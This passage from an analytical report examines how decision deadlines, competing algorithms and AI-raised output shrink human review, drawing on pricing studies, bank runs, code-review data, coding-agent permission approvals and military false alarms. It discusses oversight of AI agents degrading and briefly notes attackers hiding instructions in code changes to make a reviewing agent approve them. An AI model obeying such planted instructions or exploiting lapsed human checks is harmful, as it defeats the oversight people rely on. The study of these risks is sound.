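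Counting cases also gives a mistaken eviction the same weight as a downed airliner. A false alarm that led to a nuclear launch could do more harm than every other wrong decision in the table, though in most years no such decision arises.

### Decisions that nobody would review anyway

Some latency-bound decisions would go unreviewed even if people had time to review them. The average card payment in the table is $67, and at the assumed fraud rate a perfect reviewer would save about 7 cents on each. A four-minute review costs $2, so reviewing every payment would lose money even if shoppers were willing to wait.

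The gap is wider for advertising. ICCL puts the industry's worth at more than $117 billion, or about a fifteenth of a cent for each of the 178 trillion broadcasts. Half a minute of a reviewer's time costs 25 cents, about 380 times as much. Delay is therefore not the main reason that nearly all of the decisions in the first two rows get no human review.

Delay is a real obstacle to reviewing the small share of payments that look suspicious. Suppose software picks out the riskiest payment in every thousand, and these contain half of all fraud by value. Reviewing one costs $2 and saves about $33, so the bank would want a person to look at it if the shopper could wait. There would be about 150 million such payments a year, a thousandth of the number in the table. Even then, a bank can sometimes gain time by declining the payment and asking the cardholder to confirm it by phone. This annoys honest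 customers, but the cardholder knows whether the payment is genuine.

The wider estimate, the latency-bound share of decisions by number, is also an upper limit on how often speed alone rules out human review. The true figure is probably far lower.

### What surveys of workers add

Surveys of working conditions offer a partial check on the table, because they cover pace and deadlines in every occupation. In the United States, machinery, equipment or software controlled the workload of 2.2 per cent of workers in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024). The share was 19.3 per cent in production jobs and 61.2 per cent among people who run packaging and filling machines. Far more workers, 38.9 per cent, had a consistently fast pace, but they may be hurrying to meet a target that a manager can change.

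Other people set the pace of work for 76 per cent of workers in 2024, and another 19.2 per cent set their own pace, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers*. Machines and company targets together set the pace for less than 5 per cent. The Bureau also found that 53.5 per cent of workers could pause their work in 2025, including more than 95 per cent of software developers. It advises against comparing different years of this survey, so these figures can't show whether machines are setting the pace for more people.

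The differences between occupations fit the table better than the averages do. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 percent of workers had a self-paced workload in 2025* (2026), 88.5 per cent of managers, who make many of the decisions about hiring, lending and mergers, set their own pace. Only 3.5 per cent of healthcare practitioners and 3.4 per cent of workers in protective services, such as firefighters and police, did. But someone without a self-paced job isn't necessarily short of time. A nurse whose supervisor assigns her patients may have an hour for each.

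The most relevant questions are in the *Work Context* questionnaire of O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Workers report how often they face strict deadlines, how often their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation, and what results those decisions usually have. They also rate how serious a mistake they could make, how automated their job is and how important it is to keep up with a machine. The current release has ratings on 57 such items for 911 occupations.

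The deadline question is a poor measure of speed. Singulariki's *Time Pressure*, a page on a website that compiles these ratings, gives an average of 3.84 out of 5 across 894 occupations. Judges score 4.73, slightly above couriers at 4.71, although a judge may have weeks to write a ruling. Bartenders score 1.75 and fast-food workers 2.40, although their customers want to be served within minutes. A high score means that deadlines are frequent and strict, but they can still be weeks away. The average also gives every occupation the same weight, so a few thousand specialists count as much as millions of fast-food workers.

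European surveys also find widespread time pressure. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* draws on 36,644 interviews in 35 countries. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that transport has the largest share of workers who spend most of their time working at high speed and to tight deadlines, while machine speed is the main influence on pace in industry. In Germany, Destatis' *Work intensity* found that 54 per cent of workers often worked fast in 2021, 49 per cent were often under time pressure and 37 per cent reported both. About two-thirds therefore reported at least one, roughly thirty times the share of American workers whose workload is controlled by a machine. The questions and countries differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat stress at work as evidence of short decision windows.

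Villani (2026) finds in *Work intensification, workers wellbeing and labour compensation* that Europeans whose pace of work depends on a machine are significantly more likely to work at high speed and to tight deadlines. That could matter for reviewers if software that produces proposals faster also sets how many a person must approve in an hour. Only a minority of workers in the Eurofound survey reported that computers allocated their tasks, made their schedules or monitored their performance.

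None of these surveys can show what share of decisions are latency-bound. They count workers, not decisions, and they don't record how long a decision could have waited. O\*NET's frequency scale stops at "every day", so a paramedic who makes fifty serious decisions in a shift can get the same score as a shopkeeper who makes one. The largest omission is the decisions that machines already make, such as the approval of some 150 billion card payments a year by banks' software. Because the surveys rely on workers' answers, they cover only the decisions that automation has left to people, most of which allow enough time for a person to decide.

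### Faster reviewers and shorter windows

The estimates depend on assumed windows and review times, so the table recalculates them twice, first with every review taking half as long, and then with the original review times and every window a tenth as long.

| Definition | First estimate | Review twice as fast | Windows a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
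| Money that changes hands | 22% | 22% | 47% |
| Serious harm | 0.7% | 0.4% | 13% |

Faster review makes little difference, because most decisions either have deadlines far too short for it or already allow enough time. A two-minute review still takes 12 times as long as a shopper at a till can wait. The speed-up matters only for decisions with deadlines close to the review time. For intrusions, the latency-bound share falls from 16 per cent to about 8, and for the estimate, the share is assumed to halve in emergency medicine too.

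Shorter windows have larger effects, but both of the big increases depend on weak assumptions. The money share rises because the calculation assumes that half of all share trading would become latency-bound, which is a guess. The serious-harm share rises mainly because the calculation cuts the safe wait for an urgent triage patient from 15 minutes to 90 seconds, less than the two minutes a nurse needs. But competition can't make a heart attack progress ten times faster. If the medical windows stay as they are and every other window shrinks, the serious-harm share remains 0.7 per cent.

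If decision windows shrank tenfold, no type of decision that starts at zero would become latency-bound, although two would come close. A merger would have nine days for a week's review, and a planned strike would have two hours and 24 minutes for a two-hour review. Credit, hiring and benefit claims would still have at least seven times as long as a reviewer needs, although an understaffed team with a backlog could miss the shorter deadlines. A tenfold reduction is a severe test, and it doesn't show whether competition is actually shrinking these windows.

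The review times are the easiest part of the estimate to improve, since organisations could simply record them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report how long their staff take to review and fix a problem after a monitoring system has correctly flagged it. It also proposes that they report separately on the problems that AI agents resolve without a person, giving their share of the total and the time they take. If human review times rose during a surge of warnings, governments would know that reviewers were overloaded. Banks, hospitals and benefit offices could publish the same two sets of figures, ideally with the share of cases in which the answer came too late to be useful.

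## Evidence on whether faster rivals shorten decision time for others

Decisions that now leave ample time for human review could lose that time as rivals speed up, an effect called tempo contagion. The most detailed evidence on whether this happens comes from online shops and petrol stations, where researchers can track thousands of prices for years.

### How speed would spread

Suppose two lenders, North and South, each take two days to answer a loan application.

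1. North automates its decisions and answers in ten minutes.
2. People who applied to both lenders now have North's offer on the first morning, and some accept it at once.
3. For those people, South's window has shrunk from two days to however long they are willing to leave North's offer unanswered.
4. South can automate too, charge less so that applicants wait, concentrate on borrowers whom North refuses, or leave the market.

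If South automates, a third lender faces two fast rivals, and the pressure on it grows.

How much South loses depends on how many of its applicants also apply to North. Suppose South gets 100 suitable applicants, 20 of whom also applied to North. South used to win all 80 of those who applied only to it and half of the 20 shared applicants, for a total of 90 loans. If half of the shared applicants now take North's offer at once and South still wins half of the remaining 10, it makes 85 loans, about 6 per cent fewer. If all 100 had applied to both lenders, the same change would cut South's loans from 50 to 25.

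Faster rivals therefore shorten others' decision time only if the parties deal with the same customers or opponents, a late answer loses value, and no rule or custom fixes the pace. Firms that race to trade on out-of-date share prices meet all three conditions, as do companies whose attackers exploit software flaws ever sooner. But the slower party must also do better by speeding up than by staying slow, and the evidence on prices casts doubt on whether it does.

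Pressure to decide faster can spread among competitors even without machines. In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for medical students by offering internships earlier and earlier, up to two years before the work began, according to the economist Alvin Roth's history of the market. In 1945 medical schools agreed to withhold students' records until a set date, and hospitals began competing by giving students less time to reply. Students had ten days in 1945, but by 1949 hospitals rejected even 12 hours as too long. The race ended in the early 1950s, when students and hospitals began sending ranked lists to a central clearing house that matched them all at once, so replying first no longer helped anyone.

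### Retailers that stayed slow

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers that change prices at different speeds. They recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large US retailers from April 2018 to October 2019.

| Retailer | When it changed prices | Average price for the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – |
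| B | At any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, in the early morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 33% higher |

The retailers that repriced weekly competed with two that could reprice within the hour, yet they kept to their Sunday schedule for a year and a half. Brown and MacKay think upgrading would take significant organisational change as well as new software.

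Even the fast retailers took about 48 to 72 hours to react to D's price changes, which would have left time for a person to approve the response. In the three days after D changed a price, A changed its own price for that product 13 per cent more often than usual, and B did so 34 per cent more often.

The study is limited as evidence about human review because it covers one kind of product and can't show whether a manager or a program chose the weekly prices. Customers may also pay more at D and E for reasons unrelated to speed, such as loyalty to a familiar chemist.

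### How unequal speed can raise everyone's prices

Brown and MacKay's explanation is that a slow retailer gains little by cutting its price, because its fast rival will soon respond. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 100 − 2*p* + *r* units a week, where *p* is its own price and *r* its rival's. A shop's most profitable price is (100 + *r*)/4. If the shops set prices at the same time, both charge $33.33. If one is slow, it sets its price first, knowing how the fast one will reply.

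| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's weekly profit | Fast shop's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | $33.33 | $33.33 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| Unequal speed | $35.71 | $33.93 | $2,232 | $2,302 |

Both shops charge more and earn more when their speeds differ. The fast shop gains more, but the slow one would earn $10 a week less if it matched the fast shop's speed, even if the software were free. It would gain only by becoming the faster shop. In Brown and MacKay's model, firms that can set their own speed therefore choose different speeds.

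In a fuller model fitted to the five retailers, the difference in technology raised average prices by an estimated 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and cut the benefit to consumers by 4 per cent. These figures compare the market with a simulated one in which all five set prices simultaneously, so their accuracy depends on the model.

A few theoretical papers suggest that firms may choose to be slow. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of this research, notes that a firm may keep its pricing slow to protect high profits, even though its faster rival earns more. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) argues that a very fast algorithm undercuts the rival but also pushes the rival's prices down sooner, which eliminates the profits both firms make before prices fall to the competitive level. Firms in that model therefore prefer sluggish algorithms. Neither paper measures how real firms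 choose their speed, but both weaken the assumption that a fast rival forces others to match it.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations offer a better test over time, because since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a public database almost immediately. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations don't announce that they have bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed at least two such changes within four weeks, for example changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals.

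In a version from January 2021, Assad and colleagues report that stations whose number of daily price changes shifted went from six a day to nine. Where reply time shifted, the average fell from 64 minutes to 54. They also looked at nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations:

- In 780, neither station adopted the software.
- In 390, only one did.
- In 69, one adopted and the other followed later.
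- In about 30, both adopted in the same month.

Where one station adopted the software first, the other had followed in only 69 of 459 cases, or 15 per cent, by the end of 2018. Others may have followed later, and the method may miss adopters or mislabel stations. Still, if one station's adoption strongly pushed its rival to adopt, more rivals should have followed in the year and a half after the software arrived.

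When only one of the two stations adopted, average margins in the postcode didn't change, though a gain at one station could have offset a loss at the other. When both adopted, margins rose by about 38 per cent, starting roughly a year later. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), give an almost identical figure for small markets where every station adopted, in a summary of the later version. They report that stations there became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. A price cut wins extra customers only until the neighbouring station matches it, so faster matching leaves less to gain from cutting. The researchers suspect that the algorithms learned this, but they found no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company.

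Over a longer period, German stations did speed up. They changed prices four to five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day in early 2024, according to *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), a report by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. By 2026 the figure was above 20. Jürgen Doetsch, who runs a chain of 100 German stations, linked the increase to rivalry between neighbours and automated monitoring of their prices (Forecourt Trader, 2026). This is the best evidence from ordinary business that faster firms speed up their rivals, although Doetsch also blamed the public database, which would have made quick replies easier even without new software.

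Faster pricing affects reviewers mainly by giving them more changes to check. At 18 changes a day, a station changes its price every 80 minutes on average, which leaves plenty of time for a two-minute check. But a chain of 100 stations would need 60 hours of checking a day, up from 15 hours at the 2014 rate.

### Sellers on Amazon

Amazon's marketplace puts many sellers of the same product on one page, so they compete directly. In a study published in 2016, Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson followed 1,641 best-selling products for four months and identified over 500 sellers whose prices closely tracked a target, such as the lowest rival price. These sellers won the "Buy Box", the default purchase button, more often than others, even when they weren't the cheapest. They may also have been larger and better run, so speed may not explain all of their success.

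The economist Leon Musolff later found that some sellers program their software to raise prices at intervals so that rivals' software will raise theirs too. As with petrol, responding quickly to rivals' prices doesn't always make competition fiercer.

Automated replies can also go badly wrong without a person watching. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price eventually reached nearly $24 million. A book that started at $50 would get there in 55 rounds. At one round a day, someone checking prices weekly could have stopped the climb in time, but at one round a minute the climb would take less than an hour.

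*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) points out that a platform can influence this timing. Sellers send their price changes through Amazon's systems, so Amazon could decide how closely different sellers' updates coincide.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, shows how speed can leave people less time to decide. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday, a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed it that morning. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, withdrew about $17 billion over ten days before regulators stepped in.

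All three conditions for contagion were present. Customers were drawing on the same pool of cash. Federal insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, so most of the money was at risk for anyone who left late. Nothing limited the pace of online transfers. Each withdrawal left the remaining customers and the regulators less time to decide. The panic spread to Signature Bank in New York, which lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours that Friday.

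But people made these decisions, and software only carried them out. Many customers were start-ups with the same investors, who could warn them all at once. A bank with thousands of small, insured depositors would probably have had more time, even with an excellent app.

The run was not the only reason regulators had little time. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings and that supervisors had been slow to make it fix its problems. The bank also hadn't prepared to move its bonds quickly to the Federal Reserve as security for an emergency loan, though it could have done so months earlier, without time pressure.

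Closing the bank gave officials two days, instead of a few hours, to decide whether to protect uninsured depositors. They still wanted an answer before Asian markets opened, and announced on Sunday evening that they would protect them.

### The fear of a "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war". In this scenario, one country lets its weapons respond automatically because an attack could arrive within seconds. Its rival then has less time to respond, so it does the same. A false reading or an unexpected manoeuvre could set off a chain of responses between the two systems before commanders understand what is happening.

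The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the main share-index contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Scharre notes that no outside authority can pause a war in this way.

In his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, political scientist Michael Horowitz considers two features of autonomous weapons, faster operation and less human control. A country that fears a very quick defeat has more reason to strike first in a crisis, or to delegate decisions to machines beforehand. But Horowitz also stresses how uncertain the technology is, and commanders have reasons to avoid weapons they can't control.

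Nobody has recorded a flash war, so the case that one could happen rests on analogy, deterrence theory and war games. In a 2020 report, RAND described a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The game illustrates how this might happen but not how likely it is, since its designers chose how the machines behaved. The analogy with financial markets is also loose. Exchanges let strangers' software trade without asking permission and can cancel some trades afterwards, whereas armed forces usually have to authorise an attack and can't undo it.

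Under the three conditions, the risk is greatest where automated forces meet. Opposing drones, ships and air defences respond directly to each other, and a late reply may be useless, while a decision to invade or to widen a war can usually wait hours or days. The risk becomes much worse if leaders let reports from automated forces trigger larger attacks without review. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can easily check that the other is complying.

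### Where something else sets the pace

In many fields, a faster rival gains little because something else fixes the timetable:

- **Statutory periods.** A French home buyer can't accept a mortgage offer until the eleventh day after receiving it, so a slower lender still has time to make a better one. Large US mergers normally wait 30 days for the competition authorities, however quickly the companies finish their analysis.
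- **Common deadlines.** Public bodies in the European Union must normally give bidders for large open contracts about a month. A company that prepares its bid in an hour gains no priority over one that takes three weeks.
- **Contracts.** German pumps may change price 18 times a day, but most long-term wholesale fuel contracts use published price assessments that usually appear once a day, the Bundeskartellamt found.
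- **Opening hours.** A bank that closes for the weekend gives its managers and regulators time to think, as in March 2023.
- **Customers.** A buyer who is waiting for a property valuation can't use a final loan payment any sooner.

Some of these limits weaken when rivals can avoid them. For example, when a share exchange closes at night, its customers can still trade bitcoin.

Germany has tried to control the pace of price changes by law. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time and so can still compete to undercut each other quickly. The rule reduced the average number of price changes per station to just under eight a day, according to *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a statement from the competition authority. Checking every change at a chain of 100 stations would now take about 27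 hours a day, less than half the 2024 figure.

The rule's effect on what drivers pay is less clear. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after. It found that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while the change for diesel was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The rule took effect during an oil crisis and applied to every station at once, so the study had no unaffected stations for comparison. According to AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026), Andreas Mundt, the head of the competition authority, objected that the study looked at prices but not at how much fuel people bought at each price. If many drivers learned to fill up just before noon, they may have paid less than the average suggests.

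The limit on price increases has also been hard to enforce. By 11 May, 2,995 of 15,240 stations had together made about 17,000 increases at forbidden times, according to dpa-AFX's *Tausende Tankstellen halten sich nicht an 12-Uhr-Preisregel*. Station owners blamed slow connections and till systems. A trade association told ZDFheute's *Kartellamt* that some family businesses still have to press the button themselves at exactly noon. The rule, which slowed other stations down, gave these businesses a new deadline.

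## Workplace studies of human review as AI raises output

Most office work has no noon deadline and no rival who can answer within minutes, yet human review can disappear from it too. Researchers can see this most clearly in software companies, because the system that stores the code records who approved each change and when. A colleague usually reads and approves a developer's change before it is merged, or added to the product.

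### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The officer chose merged changes per engineer per month as the measure and set no limit on AI use. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

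The researchers used the difference-in-differences method from the study of faster parcels, with a separate starting date for each developer because developers took up AI at different times. They compared each developer with colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Output was flat in the months before developers started using AI, which suggests they weren't already speeding up. But developers chose when to start, and some may have done so just as they took on more work.

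Output hardly changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

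AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use had raised a developer's output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, neither of which was statistically significant.

### How the firm kept up

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

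| Share of changes with | Before output rose | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About half | About half |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes at the firm in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. People commented on about 65 of these, up from 39, an increase of two-thirds that roughly matches the growth in reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Staff did more careful reviewing in total, but it covered only about 21% of changes, down from 39%.

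Completion times for the slowest changes show reviewers falling behind, as the queue model predicts. In 2025, the slowest tenth of changes reached a minimum of 66 hours from the first saved work to completion. Among changes that a person had commented on, that minimum peaked near 114 hours.

The overall time then fell in early 2026 because most changes now bypassed careful review. Careful review was still slower than before output rose. The slowest tenth of commented changes took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 earlier.

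These waits probably did little to keep the firm from its target. If every change takes three days longer, the monthly count dips once and then recovers, because changes delayed in one month arrive in the next. The count stays down only if the backlog keeps growing or developers sit idle while they wait. The pressure on review therefore came mainly from a shortage of reviewing time, and the study contains no evidence that the firm lost customers while changes waited.

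Quality didn't visibly suffer, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Counting reversals doesn't detect bugs that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to modify in two years.

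One firm's experience shows that human review can shrink within a year even without an outside deadline, but not how often this happens. The company had generous budgets, many new projects and a public target that counted merged changes, so holding up a change for careful review worked against the target. The researchers also had no comparison company for the fall in review, so they could only describe it.

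Other accounts suggest that the strain is common. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer grew 200 per cent in a year and that review became a bottleneck. The share of changes that got substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent with an automated reviewer, which Anthropic sells, although a person still has to approve each change. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who saw a week's code grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

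### Whether human code review should end

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should stop requiring a person to review routine changes. He makes three claims:

- AI agents can now meet every goal of review, from finding bugs to spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost.
- Having agents write code and people approve it doesn't work. The code looks plausible, so reviewers wave it through, and the queue grows as the agents speed up.
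- Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their hours on review, while the number of bugs that only a person would catch keeps shrinking.

Monperrus would keep human approval for risky changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer. He accepts that reviewing agents may share blind spots with the models that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models as reviewers. He has no full answer to the risk that an attacker could hide instructions in a change to make the reviewing agent approve it.

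His paper has no new experiment, and one of its main pieces of evidence is a benchmark in which agents repair known faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) directly tested a different task, finding unknown faults in someone else's work. They used 1,000 past changes to public software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging.

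The best agent identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7 per cent for the best model five months earlier. It found 64 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but missed 20 per cent of those they had caught. Together, the reviewers and the agent found 82.1 per cent of the bugs, which was 32 more per hundred than the reviewers found alone and 10 more than the agent found alone.

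These results favour Monperrus on cost and speed, with several qualifications. The reviewers' 50 per cent score comes from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how good reviewers are. The test also doesn't count false alarms. On private code from a large company, the agents' performance dropped by as much as 25.5 per cent, partly because finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. People were also better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies still need human reviewers.

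Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people often approve agents' work without checking it properly, but they see this as a reason to redesign review. In their account, users have to work with an agent and monitor it at the same time, while the agent produces more than anyone can read. Users start to approve its work out of habit. They also practise the underlying skill less, so they are less able to step in when something goes wrong. The paper sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It recommends deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotating reviewers and training that preserves skills.

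Much of this evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own reports. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes more direct evidence from an experiment by Balepur and colleagues. People who used coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less well, and their advantage had largely disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent.

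Monperrus would keep people for the risky changes, but if Mitchell and colleagues are right, those people need regular practice on ordinary code to stay good at judging difficult code. The study by He and colleagues covered only ten months after the order at their company, which is too short to settle this. Developers are divided too. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer still reviews every line, while another says he no longer reads much code.

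### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Coding agents also request permission while they work, for example before running a command that could delete files. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, handle these requests. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for new users, as they had moved from approving actions in advance (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

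Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent shows them before it begins, so they evidently do object when a question seems important enough.

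An experiment by the company is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, with a rate of about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

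The check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Adding human review would have stopped only 6 more, based on what the testers caught.

Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing approval requests with its own automated check, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers worked on a practice project, and developers whose own files were at risk might review commands more carefully. The comparison also omits how often the automated check blocked harmless commands, which matters because software that blocked everything would score 100 per cent.

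None of these decisions had to be made quickly, and a tester could have studied the dangerous command for five minutes without losing anything to a rival. The fall from 17 per cent to 5 per cent suggests that repetition made the testers less attentive. Delay matters a little in real use, because an agent that asks for permission during its user's lunch break will wait for an hour.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

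In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, most of it older than today's chatbots. They used a measure called Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended on who was stronger:

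- Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46).
- Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54).

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in its summary that the losses came in decision tasks and the gains in creating content. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect, so it remained possible that newer systems would work better with people.

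*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same three researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with a margin of error from −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for people with AI was higher than about 70 per cent of scores for people alone, but higher than only about 36 per cent of scores for the better solo performer.

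The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The studies also varied widely, so the average can't predict the result for a particular workplace.

Many of these experiments gave people AI help with a task rather than asking them to approve a finished proposal. The results are still discouraging for human review of decisions that a machine makes better than the reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though they warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this. If dividing the work does explain the better results, a code reviewer would add more by asking whether customers need a feature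 than by repeating the machine's search for bugs.

### Wages, accuracy and waiting

To compare these costs, suppose a developer costs an employer $90 an hour and takes half an hour to review a change, and one change in ten contains a bug. The catch rates come from Yang and colleagues' test, in which a machine review took 9.8 minutes and cost $2.97.

| Reviewer | Cost of reviewing 100 changes | Bugs caught out of 10 |
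|---|---|---|
| Person | $4,500 | 5.0 |
| Machine | $297 | 7.2 |
| Both | $4,797 | 8.2 |

Anthropic's more thorough reviewer costs more, at $15 to $25 per change, and takes about 20 minutes (Dominguez, 2026). That price is still about half the cost of a human reviewer or less.

A person who is the only reviewer catches five bugs for $4,500 in wages, or $900 per bug. A person who reviews after the machine catches only one additional bug for the same wages. The real gain may be smaller, because the table doesn't account for the possibility that people search less hard once a machine has reviewed the code. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that experts reported, but not the number of serious ones, and saved the experts no time.

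Suppose that human review also delays each change by a day, that the delay loses $10 of the change's value, and that the author needs ten minutes, worth $15, to resume the work. The $10 is a high estimate, since at 250 changes a year it implies that each developer's work adds over $900,000 to annual profit. The table shows how much a missed bug would have to cost for human review to pay for itself.

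| | Instant review | Review with a day's wait |
|---|---|---|
| The person is the only reviewer | $900 | $1,400 |
| A machine has already reviewed the change | $4,400 | $6,900 |

The day's wait raises the threshold by a little over half, and the machine's review raises it almost fivefold. On these assumptions, most of the case against human review of routine code is the expense of paying a person to find the few bugs a machine missed. Even a reviewer who answered instantly would be hard to justify if a missed bug cost $2,000.

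The queue at the company that He and colleagues studied also depended largely on how much the company spent on reviewers. To keep commenting on 39 per cent of changes in April 2026, its staff would have had to review about 56 more out of every 310. At $45 per review, that is about $8 per change submitted. The company was already spending $856 per developer a month on Claude Code, or about $19 per change, so it could probably have afforded the reviewers, although people who know the code well take time to hire and train. Managers may have doubted that the extra reviews were worth $8, and they would have had little reason to change their minds because the rate of reversals was flat.

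Whether human review is worth its cost depends on the kind of change. If a machine missed 40 per cent of the bugs that a person would catch in a company's private code, human review would catch two more bugs per hundred changes, and the threshold for instant review would fall from $4,400 to $2,250. For code that moves customers' money, where a single bug could cost $50,000, human review is worth its cost in every cell of the table. Delay is the largest cost only for urgent work, such as repairing a checkout page that is losing $1,000 an hour, and a team can move that change to the front of the queue.

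## Case records of false alarms and the time people had to catch them

A software team can usually reverse a change that a hurried reviewer approved by mistake, but a navy can't undo a missile strike on an airliner. Official inquiries and declassified memos describe several cases in which people had only minutes to decide whether a reported attack was real. All the reported attacks below were false alarms except the one on USS Stark, whose crew reacted too late.

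| Case | Warning | Time to decide | Main checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Screens showed an all-out Soviet attack | 3 to 7 minutes for the president | Satellites and radars | Ruled false in 6 to 8 minutes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Screens showed changing numbers of missiles | 3 to 7 minutes for the president | Sensors, other command posts | Ruled false within minutes, but bomber crews started engines |
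| Petrov, 1983 | Satellites reported five US missiles | Up to 30 minutes for Soviet leaders | Size of the attack, ground radar | Petrov judged it false |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Iraqi jet approached the ship | Several minutes | Radio calls | 37 sailors died |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Aircraft approached the ship | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Radio calls, airline timetable | 290 people died |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Radar detected a rocket resembling a US missile | Roughly 10 minutes | The rocket's course | Russia stood down |
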